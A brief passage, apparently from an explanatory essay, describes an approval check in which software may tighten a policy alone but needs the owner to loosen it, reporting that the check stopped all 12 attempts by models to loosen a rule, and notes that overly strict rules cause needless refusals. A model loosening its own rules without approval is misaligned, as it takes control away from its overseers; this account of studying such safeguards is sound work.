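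Zhan and colleagues let software tighten a policy automatically but require the owner's approval to loosen it. In their tests, the check stopped all 12 attempts by models to loosen a rule. Requiring approval only to loosen a rule is a sensible default for a door lock, but a rule can also be too strict, as the basic-economy rule shows. After tightening or loosening a rule, an airline would have to replay old conversations and look at individual refusals as well as the overall rate.
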